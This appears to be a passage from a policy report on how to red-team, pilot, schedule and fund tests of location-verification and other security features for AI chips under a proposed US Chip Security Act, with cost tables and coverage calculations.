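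The June text gives Commerce a year to impose its first requirement. If the test can be completed within that year, it won't delay the requirement past the deadline, and even a small chance of avoiding a bad rule would justify running it.

The loss *L* from a flawed ping check is fairly small if officials only add the check to existing licences and inspections, but much larger if they relax export limits because they trust it.

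### A checklist for pass, repair and stop

Whichever legal form Congress chooses, officials need rules for deciding whether test results justify a requirement. The thresholds below are the illustrative ones given earlier for a location check.

| Question | Pass | Repair and retest | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does evasion cost per chip at the stated scale? | More than the published mark | Less, but an update can fix the flaw | Less, and the flaw is in hardware that nobody can update |
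| How many planted moves did the verifier miss? | Under 1%, with 95% confidence | Too few moves to tell, or misses with a fixable cause | Still too many after repair |
| How often do honest chips raise an alarm? | At most once a year per thousand chips | More often, but mainly at a few sites | More often everywhere, with no reliable way to clear them |
| Does the feature create a new way to attack the chip? | Testers found none | They found one that a patch closes | Outsiders could take over or disable many chips, and no patch prevents it |
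| Was the test demanding enough? | It covered attacks by the owner, and the team found most planted flaws | The team ran out of time or found few planted flaws | The chipmaker refused access or blocked publication |

A feature should have to pass on every line, because a strong result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. "Stop" means the feature no longer counts towards the legal requirement, and the chips it covered would go back to random audits. Limiting repairs to two rounds would prevent a chipmaker from endlessly promising another update.

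Suppose a red team evades a location check on 1,000 chips at a cost of $60,000 per chip. The check would pass if the threshold were fixed at $50,000, but fail badly if the threshold were December's price gap of at least $225,000. If the attack keeps each chip offline for three weeks, the fix might be to distrust any chip that is silent for more than 14 days, instead of 30. The red team would then try to speed up its attack, and the pilot would show whether the shorter limit caused too many false alarms at honest data centres.

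The office that has to meet the statutory deadline should not also run the tests. NIST could publish the result against each line, since it is part of the Commerce Department but does not issue export licences. If the department's leaders want to accept a feature that failed, they should have to explain why to Congress in writing.

Officials should also demand more evidence as the consequences of an error grow. A location check that only helps inspectors decide where to go first could start after a successful pilot, because a wrong answer would waste little more than a trip. A check that satisfies a legal requirement should pass the whole list. Foster plans to propose a still stronger law next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Under that law, a false alarm could shut down an honest customer's machine. One false alarm a year per thousand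 chips would mean 1,000 wrongful shutdowns a year for every million chips, so a limit that suits a location check would be much too high.

Approval also has to be reversible. The June text lets Commerce waive requirements for reasons including the burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. But it has no comparable procedure for when someone breaks a mechanism. Commerce could amend its rule, but that might take months while the attack spread. Congress could instead provide that a confirmed class break suspends a feature's approval within 30 days and brings back random audits until a repaired version passes.

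## Fitting the stages into a short window

Some supporters of a quick mandate think a full programme of tests would end too late to matter. They argue that chips without the feature pile up every month and that foreign chipmakers may win customers whom American law can't reach. They also argue that the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and that a dangerous capability could arrive before the tests end. Ansari adds that governments can impose hardware features only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may last no longer than the features take to develop and spread.

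### How short is the window?

The claim about accumulation has the best evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

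But much of this growth lies outside any export rule. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including domestically made chips. The June 2026 House text does not direct Commerce to regulate chips inside the United States. An export rule would therefore mainly affect the remaining 18% or so, plus any chips diverted from there to China.

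The evidence that foreign chips are gaining ground is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in key segments and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Chinese chipmakers may soon face less American competition at home. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips in China in the quarter that ended in October, all of them less advanced, but has told investors to count on no sales there in future.

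Smuggling probably won't close China's gap in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, but Chinese companies would need millions to come much closer to the largest American ones. Sales of non-American chips to data centres in places such as Malaysia matter more for a verification law, but these figures don't measure them. If those sales are rising, a rushed feature that often disrupts honest customers could make them rise faster. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari describes, overly strict export controls can also accelerate a rival's own chip development.

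Falling compute requirements are easier to document, at least for running models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. For cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A capability that first appears in a large data centre may therefore run about a year later on a home computer, where location checks on data-centre chips would not detect it.

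Large numbers of chips will still be valuable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that prices have fallen most steeply for running already-trained models, and that training remains expensive. A group that wants to train a frontier model, or run thousands of copies of one, still needs data-centre hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* projects a compute shortage soon if current trends continue, particularly for AI agents that process long inputs. Falling compute requirements limit what a verification feature can achieve whenever it arrives, so they are only a modest reason to hurry.

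Forecasts of when AI will become dangerously capable are the least settled part of the argument, and those published in 2026 range from a few years to several decades. Rehman complains that some deadlines in the Chip Security Act are longer than her own AI timelines, and wants Commerce to move much faster than the law would require.

Legislators can see how that dispute affects the case for testing without settling it. Suppose a software check could be ready in one year and a hardware feature in four, and a red team would add eight months to either. If the chance of a dangerous capability arriving is 5% a year, the delay raises the chance that it arrives before the check or feature is ready by about three percentage points in both cases. If the chance is 40% a year, the delay adds 17 points for the software check but only four for the hardware feature, which would probably have come too late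 anyway. Short timelines therefore strongly support quick software measures and inspections, but only weakly support skipping tests of new circuits.

### How long the stages take

Published durations are incomplete, and several are for related technologies. The pilot and red-team figures in the table come from the illustrative programmes described earlier.

| Step | Example or estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
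| Monitoring software | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from first report to general release | 5 months |
| Firmware | A minimal licence check on suitable existing chips | Up to a year |
| Firmware | Petrie and Aarne's estimate up to deployment, if integration is easy | 2–4 years |
| Pilot | 10,000 chips, to count false alarms | 6 months |
| Red team | Six people with full documentation | 8 months |
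| Laboratory evaluation | A new smart-card chip at the strictest level | About 3 person-months |
| Prototype processor | Arm's Morello, from announcement to planned board | About 28 months |
| Repaired chip | Raspberry Pi's RP2350, from public attack to sale | About 7 months |
| Production chips | Petrie and Aarne's estimate for reaching all leading designs | 1–4 years |

The hardware examples could understate or overstate the time needed. Morello's 28 months leave out years of earlier research, but a small test chip might take less time than Morello, which was a complete high-performance processor. The RP2350 is far simpler than an AI processor, so repairing a full-size AI chip would probably take longer than the RP2350's seven months.

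Certification time is harder to estimate because AI chips have no established scheme for these features, so there is no queue to measure. A new scheme could create one quickly. If a single qualified laboratory needed eight months per product, the fourth firm in line would wait two years for its evaluation to begin. Governments could avoid this by training several laboratories while the first prototypes are still in development.

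### Running the stages in series or in parallel

The next table uses these durations to schedule a software location check and a feature that needs new circuits, in months from the start. Both schedules assume one month to write the claim and pass mark, two months for an official review, and no certification queue. The software schedule allows three months for repairs and retesting. The schedule for new circuits allows ten months to repair and retest a prototype and one year for the first production chip, which is the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range.

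| Stage | Software, serial | Software, overlapping | New circuit, serial | New circuit, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Build or harden | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–29 | 1–29 |
| Red team | 12–20 | 1–9 | 29–37 | 29–37 |
| Repair and retest | 20–23 | 9–12 | 37–47 | During production and pilot |
| Production chip | None | None | 47–59 | 37–49 |
| Pilot | 6–12 | 3–9 | 59–65 | 49–55 |
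| Official review | 23–25 | 10–12 | 65–67 | 53–55 |
| Total | 25 | 12 | 67 | 55 |

Overlapping the stages cuts the software schedule by more than half. The red team can start on the existing version while engineers harden it, and the pilot can run at the same time in other data centres. The schedule then takes 12 months: one for the claim, eight for the red team and three for repairs. Each month cut from the red team's work would bring the result forward by a month, but shortening the pilot would save no time because it runs alongside that work.

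This schedule has no slack. A second round of repairs would add three months. If the red team forced a major redesign in month eight, the pilot's false-alarm rate would apply only to the old software, and the sponsor would have to repeat at least part of the pilot.

For a new circuit, overlapping the stages cuts only about a year from a schedule of five and a half years, leaving 55 months. Engineers can attack the logic on an FPGA during the first 29 months, but they can't glitch or probe a chip until it has been made. Designing and making the prototype and then the production chip takes 40 of the 55 months. Cancelling the eight months of red-team work would shorten the schedule by 15%, but the design would go into production without that testing.

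The overlapping schedule also skips making a repaired prototype before the production chip. If the repair didn't work, the manufacturer would find out only after making the more expensive production version. The first production chips would arrive in month 49, just beyond the slow end of CNAS's estimate, and would still take years to spread.

### The cost of a year's delay

If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the stock *t* years ago was *g*^(−*t*) of today's, and the share made since then is 1 − *g*^(−*t*). If *g* is 2.5 and a feature starts shipping on all new chips today, it will cover 1 − 2.5^(−3), or about 94%, of the stock in three years. If it starts shipping a year later, it will cover 84% on the same date.

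The formula leaves out retired chips. That is reasonable, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* concludes that retirements probably have little effect on the total. It adds that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

*g* should be the annual growth in the stock of computing power, but Epoch AI's 2.5 is the growth in new sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power in place at the end of that year was new. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 2.5 × 2/3, or 1.67 times the stock at the end of 2025, and the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.7. The same calculation for 2027 gives about 2.6, and the factor will keep approaching 2.5 if sales continue to grow at that pace. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a higher average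 of 3.3 since 2022, which includes the boom of 2023.

The table shows the share of the stock that a feature would cover three years from now.

| Yearly growth (*g*) | Ships now | Ships in one year | Ships in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 56% | 33% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| 3.3 | 97% | 91% | 70% |

If growth slows, a delay lowers coverage by more percentage points, because old chips remain a large share of the total for longer. At a growth factor of 1.5, a one-year delay lowers coverage by 15 points, compared with 10 points at 2.5.

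If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, waiting a year adds 1.5 times today's stock to the amount that lacks the feature. Waiting eight months would increase the uncovered amount by 84%, and two months by 16%. Those chips would still be in use three years later, but they would be a small percentage of total computing power by then, which can also make the delay look harmless.

The formula is based on computing power, which grows more quickly than the number of chips because each generation is faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, shipments of Broadcom-supplied AI chips rose by about 65% in units while their computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. An inspector counting chips will therefore find a larger share of older ones than the table suggests.

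### How retrofits change the result

A software check can also run on some chips already in use. If *r* is the share of the older computing power that receives the update, coverage becomes 1 − (1 − *r*) × *g*^(−*t*). With a one-year delay and half of the older computing power updated, coverage after three years is 92%, almost the same as if the feature had started shipping immediately.

The update fully makes up for a year's delay when *r* reaches 1 − 1/*g*, or 60% at a growth factor of 2.5. That would be hard to reach because Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia would have to update nearly all of its chips in use, or other chipmakers would have to join in. Fleet Intelligence does not yet support attestation on Hopper chips, although engineers have demonstrated a location check on the H100.

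Smugglers won't install the update voluntarily, so retrofits help most when investigators know which chips ought to have it. The June text would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. If a chip never reported in, investigators would then at least have its serial number and last known owner, whereas without the record they might not know it was missing.

### Ways to save time

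Governments could start with software and add hardware protection in later chips. Petrie describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect an international body to begin similarly, with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, then work on a permanent one.

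The drawback is that chips sold in the meantime will be less secure, because they will never get the new circuits. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, those chips would make up only 6% of it three years after all new chips started shipping with the hardware version. The larger danger is that the interim software version becomes permanent, because firms that have paid to comply once will resist paying again. To prevent this, the law could set a date after which the software version no longer counts towards the requirement on newly designed chips.

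Testing a software check while officials draft the rules saves more time than any other option, but officials must publish a proposal before they have all the results. Commerce could propose two versions, one that accepts pings and one that relies on audits until the pings pass testing, and choose between them in the final rule. Companies would have to comment on a version that might never apply, but that is a minor burden compared with months of delay.

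Chip designers could reserve circuit space for a hardware feature before its design is final. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would need about 0.5% of an H100's area. Designers routinely add third-party circuit blocks, and Petrie suggests placing the security blocks where signal timing has slack. If reserving the space let the designer complete half of the production chip's one-year schedule while the red team was still attacking the prototype, the total would fall from 55 months to 49.

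It could save much more if it prevented a feature from missing a chip generation. Upgrade cycles last around two years, so a red team that reported one month after tape-out could delay the feature by two years. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, 6.25 times as much of it would then lack the feature. Sponsors should therefore plan the red team's schedule backwards from the tape-out date.

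Reserved space costs money even if the feature fails its tests, and a repair that doesn't fit has to wait for the next chip generation. Ansari thinks Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add glitch detectors and defences against attackers who measure power use. If each block needed three times as many, the reserve would have to be about 1.5% of the chip.

Commerce could also limit the first rules to high-risk destinations, since the June text lets requirements vary by region and company. This would save time and make alarms more useful. In the earlier example of a million chips, 90 of the 1,090 alarms in a month were real. If all the diversion happened among 100,000 chips in a few countries and the rule covered only those chips, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from 8% to 47%.

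Smugglers would respond by buying in unlisted countries. If half of them did, the verifier would catch only 45 of the 100 diverted chips, and the share of alarms that were real would fall to 31%. Honest operators in the listed countries would also face a burden that competitors elsewhere would not, and Malaysian customers already complain about this. Commerce could reduce both problems by reviewing the list every quarter and adding a random sample of buyers from unlisted countries.

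Commerce could also start with reports instead of penalties. The final rule under the June text may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. For the first six months, Commerce could use those reports only to decide where to send inspectors. The rule would start on time and produce data on false alarms from firms that had not volunteered, though smugglers would have the same six months to learn how the check works.

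### Can the tests meet the one-year deadline?

If the June deadlines survive and the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026, Commerce's report to Congress will be due on 29 July 2027, its proposed rule on 27 September and the first requirement by the end of that year. A software programme that started on the day of enactment would need all 12 months, even if every stage overlapped.

The deadline for the report to Congress is harder to meet. The report has to identify the mechanisms that Commerce plans to propose, and the first requirement has to be consistent with the report's recommendations, but the red team would not finish until the end of September. Commerce could ask the team for interim findings in June and state in the report that its recommendation on pings depends on the remaining work. It could also start the tests before enactment, since neither a red team nor a pilot needs the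 new law. If the stages ran one after another, they would end in January 2029, 13 months after the December 2027 deadline.

Industry cooperation will probably decide whether 12 months is realistic. Foster said Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The trade association's complaint that the requirements are untested can also be true, because a company may be able to install a check that nobody has yet attacked. If Nvidia supplied firmware, documents and sample chips in January, the red team could start on schedule. If it took until April, the programme would miss the deadline by at least two months, and Commerce would have to begin with audits.

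No new circuit could meet the deadline. On the overlapping schedule, the first production chips would arrive in early 2031 and the pilot would end that July, three years and seven months after the deadline. Audits or software can satisfy the first requirement without new circuits.

The provision for stronger mechanisms fits hardware better, but its deadline is ambiguous. Commerce must complete its first assessment within two years of enactment and may require improvements up to two years after completing it. If the two years run only from the first assessment, the power would expire at the end of 2030, seven months before the hardware pilot ended. But Commerce must repeat the assessment annually for three more years. If each assessment starts a new two-year period, the power would last until the end of 2033, late enough for a new circuit on either schedule. Congress could resolve the ambiguity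 by stating that the two years run from the most recent assessment.

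## Who would pay for the testing

A test programme needs funding by January 2027, when it has to start, but the U.S. House of Representatives' June text of the Chip Security Act provides none. The text directs Commerce to "develop incentives" for industry to adopt chip security mechanisms and, at the two-year stage, to support research where necessary. Unless the final law adds money, Commerce would have to pay for both out of its ordinary budget.

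The official cost estimate has no line item for testing either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost for the March committee version at $12 million over 2026–2031. That would pay for ten full-time-equivalent staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finalise rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports. The estimate also leaves out most of industry's costs. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, with no presumption of approval, so federal budget rules do not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business.

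### Can the export-control bureau run the tests?

BIS has few people to spare. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal year 2026, and he asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. He also wanted 38 more engineers and technical experts for licensing. The licensing division had 218 employees to review more than 30,000 applications a year, or about 140 each, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs.

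The administration requested $450 million for the bureau as a whole, up from the $235 million enacted for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The Senate bill would give BIS $414.2 million, which covers most of the requested increase, according to the Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. But federal funding runs out after 11 December 2026, and negotiators have been discussing a stopgap into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). A stopgap usually holds agencies to the previous year's budget and delays new programmes. If the new engineers arrived in April, they would have less than four months before Commerce's report to Congress is due.

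Another bill would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service system, at pay comparable to that of senior officials. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological* (2026) puts the cost at about $390,000 a year per expert. A few of these experts could write a red team's contract and judge its report, but somebody would still have to pay for a laboratory to carry out the attacks.

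### Money already on offer

Longview Philanthropy made the clearest offer in 2025, when it announced plans to distribute $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. It meant the money to cover red-teaming and much else, including prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, and workshops. It was also considering a seed grant of $2 million to $10 million, possibly from the same money, for an organisation that would build working flexHEG devices within two to three years.

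Longview sensibly prioritized attacks on the parts that many features share, such as secure boot and the memory that stores keys, and it was most interested in flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture. A team that finds one of those flaws in an H100 learns something about every feature that relies on the same part.

Other money has gone into design and building. ARIA, a British government research agency, has commissioned work on flexHEG. Nvidia has presumably paid to develop Fleet Intelligence, which it gives away, but that is a different expense from paying outsiders to try to defeat it. The British government put £83.5 million into the programme that produced Morello, an example of how much a state may spend on one security technology once it commits.

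### Proposals for a larger programme

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who wrote the $30 million proposal that IFP published, argue that the market will not supply this technology in time. They say that no ordinary chip or AI company has all the necessary skills, resources and incentives, and that private firms tend to underinvest in public goods such as security. They compare AI today to the used-car market before the odometer, when only sellers knew how far a car had travelled.

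Ammann and Dalrymple suggest two ways to organise the work. In a programme like DARPA's, a public agency pays several competing teams to try different designs at the same time. A focused research organisation is usually a non-profit that uses public or private money to bring engineers together for a few years to reach a specific technical goal. They expect the research organisation to move faster and the DARPA model to explore more ideas. They warn against relying on unconnected academic grants, which they think would produce slow work with little relevance to the most advanced chips.

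Test failures are easier to report when several teams compete. An organisation that has spent three years on one design will find it hard to report that the design failed, whereas a DARPA manager with three designs can drop one and still have a successful programme. A funder that chooses a single organisation should keep the red-team budget outside that organisation.

CNAS would rely more on existing institutions. It recommended that NIST work with government funders to plan and support research on AI chip security in academic and private laboratories. In a later working paper, CNAS named possible funders, including DARPA, the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons and the National Semiconductor Technology Center.

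Parts of that route look weaker now. GAO has told Commerce to produce plans and timelines for the semiconductor centre, and Commerce agreed. NIST dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw research programmes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 semiconductor funding law, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. NIST may still be the best body to publish the results, but it would need new staff as well as new money.

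### How an advance market commitment would work

CNAS also wanted Commerce to use advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet if it meets a published standard. Donors have used them for vaccines. For a secure AI chip, a commitment could work as follows, with illustrative figures.

1. Commerce publishes the claim, the pass mark and a deadline, and appoints a tester that no chipmaker controls.
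2. Congress provides $30 million at the start, and Commerce signs a binding contract to pay $1,500 for each of the first 20,000 chips sold with a feature that has passed.
3. Chipmakers decide whether to compete, and pay for their own development.
4. The tester attacks the samples. A firm that fails gets nothing, but it can repair the feature and try again before the deadline.
5. A firm that passes collects the $1,500 on each lawful sale until the money runs out. Commerce holds back a fifth of each payment for two years and keeps it if anyone demonstrates a class break.
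6. In return, the firm agrees to go on selling the feature afterwards at a capped price.

The $1,500 is about 2% of the April 2026 US price of a B300. Suppose a firm spends $15 million developing the feature, and the feature has a 50% chance of passing. If we ignore the money held back, the firm would expect to receive 0.5 × $30 million, or $15 million, and just break even. If two such firms competed and split the money when both passed, each would expect to receive only 37.5% of the total, so Commerce would have to offer $40 million for both to break even.

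This arrangement protects taxpayers because they pay nothing for a feature that fails. Grants suit earlier work better, since a university group that spends six months attacking a prototype has no chips to sell. The commitment also doesn't pay the tester, and with $30 million at stake, chipmakers have a reason to lobby for an easy test.

The larger problem is that $30 million is a small sum to Nvidia, which earned 80 times as much from less-advanced chips in China in one recent quarter. Cash may be a stronger incentive for smaller companies that could make an enclosure or an interlock. Nvidia would probably care more about easier export licences, but granting them as a reward is risky because the feature might later fail.

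### What testing one feature might cost

The budget below covers a software location check from prototype to retest. A specialist costs $390,000 a year, the Congressional Budget Office's figure for technical experts, and a pilot staff member costs $240,000, its figure for ordinary BIS employees. Hardware prices are from April 2026.

| Item | Basis | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Software prototype | Top of the estimate that Ansari cites | $1.00 |
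| Red team | Six people for eight months | $1.56 |
| Chips for the red team | Two eight-chip B300 servers at $550,000 | $1.10 |
| Laboratory equipment | As in Ledger Donjon's attack on the RP2350 | $0.25 |
| Bounty prizes | One award in each of the four illustrative tiers | $3.28 |
| Chips for bounty entrants | Two each for ten teams | $1.38 |
| Pilot staff | Ten people for six months | $1.20 |
| Servers for secret moves | 30 bought for $16.5 million and resold at 70% of the price | $4.95 |
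| Transport | 300 moves at $5,000 each | $1.50 |
| Retest | Six people for three months | $0.59 |
| Total | | $16.8 |

The resale value and the transport cost are guesses, and the budget leaves out the chipmaker's repairs. The total also depends heavily on server prices. At the US prices reported in December, $770,000 to $1.2 million per server, it would be about $20 million to $26 million.

The secret moves are the most expensive part, and the sponsor would need the full $16.5 million for servers before reselling any. It could save about $4.3 million by using ten servers instead of 30. With ten servers, if the verifier caught all 100 moves, the sponsor could be confident only that the verifier misses fewer than 3% of moves, instead of fewer than 1%. That may be good enough for a check that only helps inspectors choose where to go.

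A funder with $4.5 million could pay for the prototype, the red team with its chips and equipment, and the retest. That amount is within Longview's funding range. The testing would show how cheaply an owner can fool the check, which is the most important thing to learn before a mandate.

Testing a feature that needs new circuits would require a test chip instead of the software prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design would take 10 to 40 person-years, which would cost $2.4 million to $9.6 million at the earlier rate of about $240,000 per person-year. The total would be about $18 million to $25 million. That total is probably too low for a test chip made with the newest manufacturing process, and a production chip would cost far more.

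### Why the smuggling total does not settle the matter

Supporters of the Act often point to the scale of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months. *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the chair of the House committee on China cited charges over "billions of dollars" of chips when the bill passed in March. A $16.8 million test looks cheap next to the $2.5 billion of servers in that month's Super Micro case, since it would cost 0.7% of that amount.

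But the $2.5 billion is the alleged value of the hardware, which the buyers paid for. The harm to American security could be larger or smaller. Prosecutors also uncovered the scheme without a location check, and nobody knows how much of it a check would have prevented. Testing a feature doesn't stop smuggling by itself, so it is worth paying for only if the result leads officials to make a better decision.

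A fairer comparison uses the earlier example, in which the red team has a 40% chance of preventing a bad mandate. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the test pays for itself if that mandate would have done more than $42 million of damage. A check that had no effect on security but cost exporters $100 per chip in installation and false alarms would do $100 million of damage over a million chips.

Lawmakers should also compare the test with other uses of the money. BIS wants nearly $152 million for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The test would cost about as much as 35 of these hires for a year. The agents might catch more smugglers in 2027, but they could not tell Congress whether to trust a feature that will go into millions of chips.

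### Comparing the payers

| Payer | Incentive | Speed | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Easier licences, or milder rules | Fast if willing | Complete | They profit from a pass, or from delay |
| Cloud firms | Fewer audits and false alarms | Fast | Their own servers and networks | They favour whatever disrupts them least |
| Philanthropies | Reducing risks from AI | Months | Retail chips, unless a firm helps | They may want the features to succeed |
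| Exporting governments | Export controls that work | Slow, because of budgets | Can make access a licence condition | Officials with a deadline want a pass |
| Groups of states | Evidence that rivals can accept | Slowest | Needs consent from chipmakers' home governments | Each side wants to inspect more than it reveals |

Chipmakers could afford the tests. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against his Gain AI Act, which is more than the $4.5 million cost of the programme. The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the mechanisms are "untested" would be more convincing if its members offered to pay for a test.

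Their strongest reason for reluctance is foreign competition. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, recalls that Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers then sold satellites without American parts. The article warns that the same could happen with chips, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. This argument is about the burden of a mandate rather than the price of a test. Honest customers might switch to Huawei if a feature kept disconnecting them, but they would not switch over the cost of testing, which is about $17 per chip if $16.8 million is spread over a million chips.

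Cloud firms are better placed to pay for the pilot than for the attack, because they own the machines and would suffer from the false alarms but can't see inside the chip. They could also lend servers for the secret moves, as long as only one senior manager at each firm knew. This would remove the largest item from the budget.

Philanthropies can start funding tests before Congress acts, but they have a bias too. Longview, for example, calls these mechanisms promising and funds people to build them as well as people to break them. Longview also requires testers of new devices to coordinate closely with the developers, which gives the testers better access but could make them reluctant to embarrass the people they work with. Longview could reduce that risk by having a separate panel choose the testers.

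Governments have the best reason to pay, because they will rely on the results and everyone benefits from them. Fines are a poor source of money for testing, even though they are large. Kessler puts BIS penalties at $324 million in 2025, about 19 times the test budget, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of new BIS agents. But the Congressional Budget Office notes that BIS can spend only a portion of its fines without further approval from Congress. An agency that paid for tests out of fines would also gain financially from a verifier that raised more alarms.

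It makes sense for groups of states to pay for the testing when the feature is meant to verify a treaty. China and the United States would each have little reason to believe a test that the other paid for. Each side could fund its own red team, much as Soviet and American scientists each brought their own methods to the joint experiment of 1988. A second team would add about $1.6 million in labour, which is little compared with the harm from a disputed result.

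For a US export rule, the most practical split is probably for a philanthropy to pay for the first attacks immediately and for Congress to fund the full red team and the pilot. Chipmakers would provide samples and documents and pay for repairs.

### Keeping a vendor-funded test independent

Congress may prefer to make chipmakers pay for all the testing. A laboratory that depends on Nvidia for its next contract has a reason to stop looking for flaws once it has done enough to seem thorough. Guaranteed publication and a fixed fee would remove some of that pressure, but the chipmaker could still hire a different laboratory next time.

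A better arrangement is for chipmakers to pay into a fund they do not control. NIST could hold the money and assign each product at random to one of several qualified laboratories, so a lenient laboratory would not win more work. The staff who lead a test could agree not to work for the product's maker for two years afterwards. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, so the charge would have to be a genuine fee for testing, or apply to all advanced chips, including those sold in the United States.

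The fund should register every test before it starts. Otherwise, a firm could commission four laboratories, receive three bad reports and show Congress only the fourth. Firms could still order private tests during development, and Congress should encourage them to, but only registered tests would count towards a legal requirement. If a firm withdrew before a registered test ended, the register would show the date and the laboratory would publish what it had found by then.

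NIST could also check the laboratories by occasionally sending them a product with planted flaws. A laboratory that missed most of the flaws would lose its place in the pool. These checks would produce no verdict on any real chip, so chipmakers would be unlikely to pay for them voluntarily, and the fund should set aside a fixed share for them from the start.
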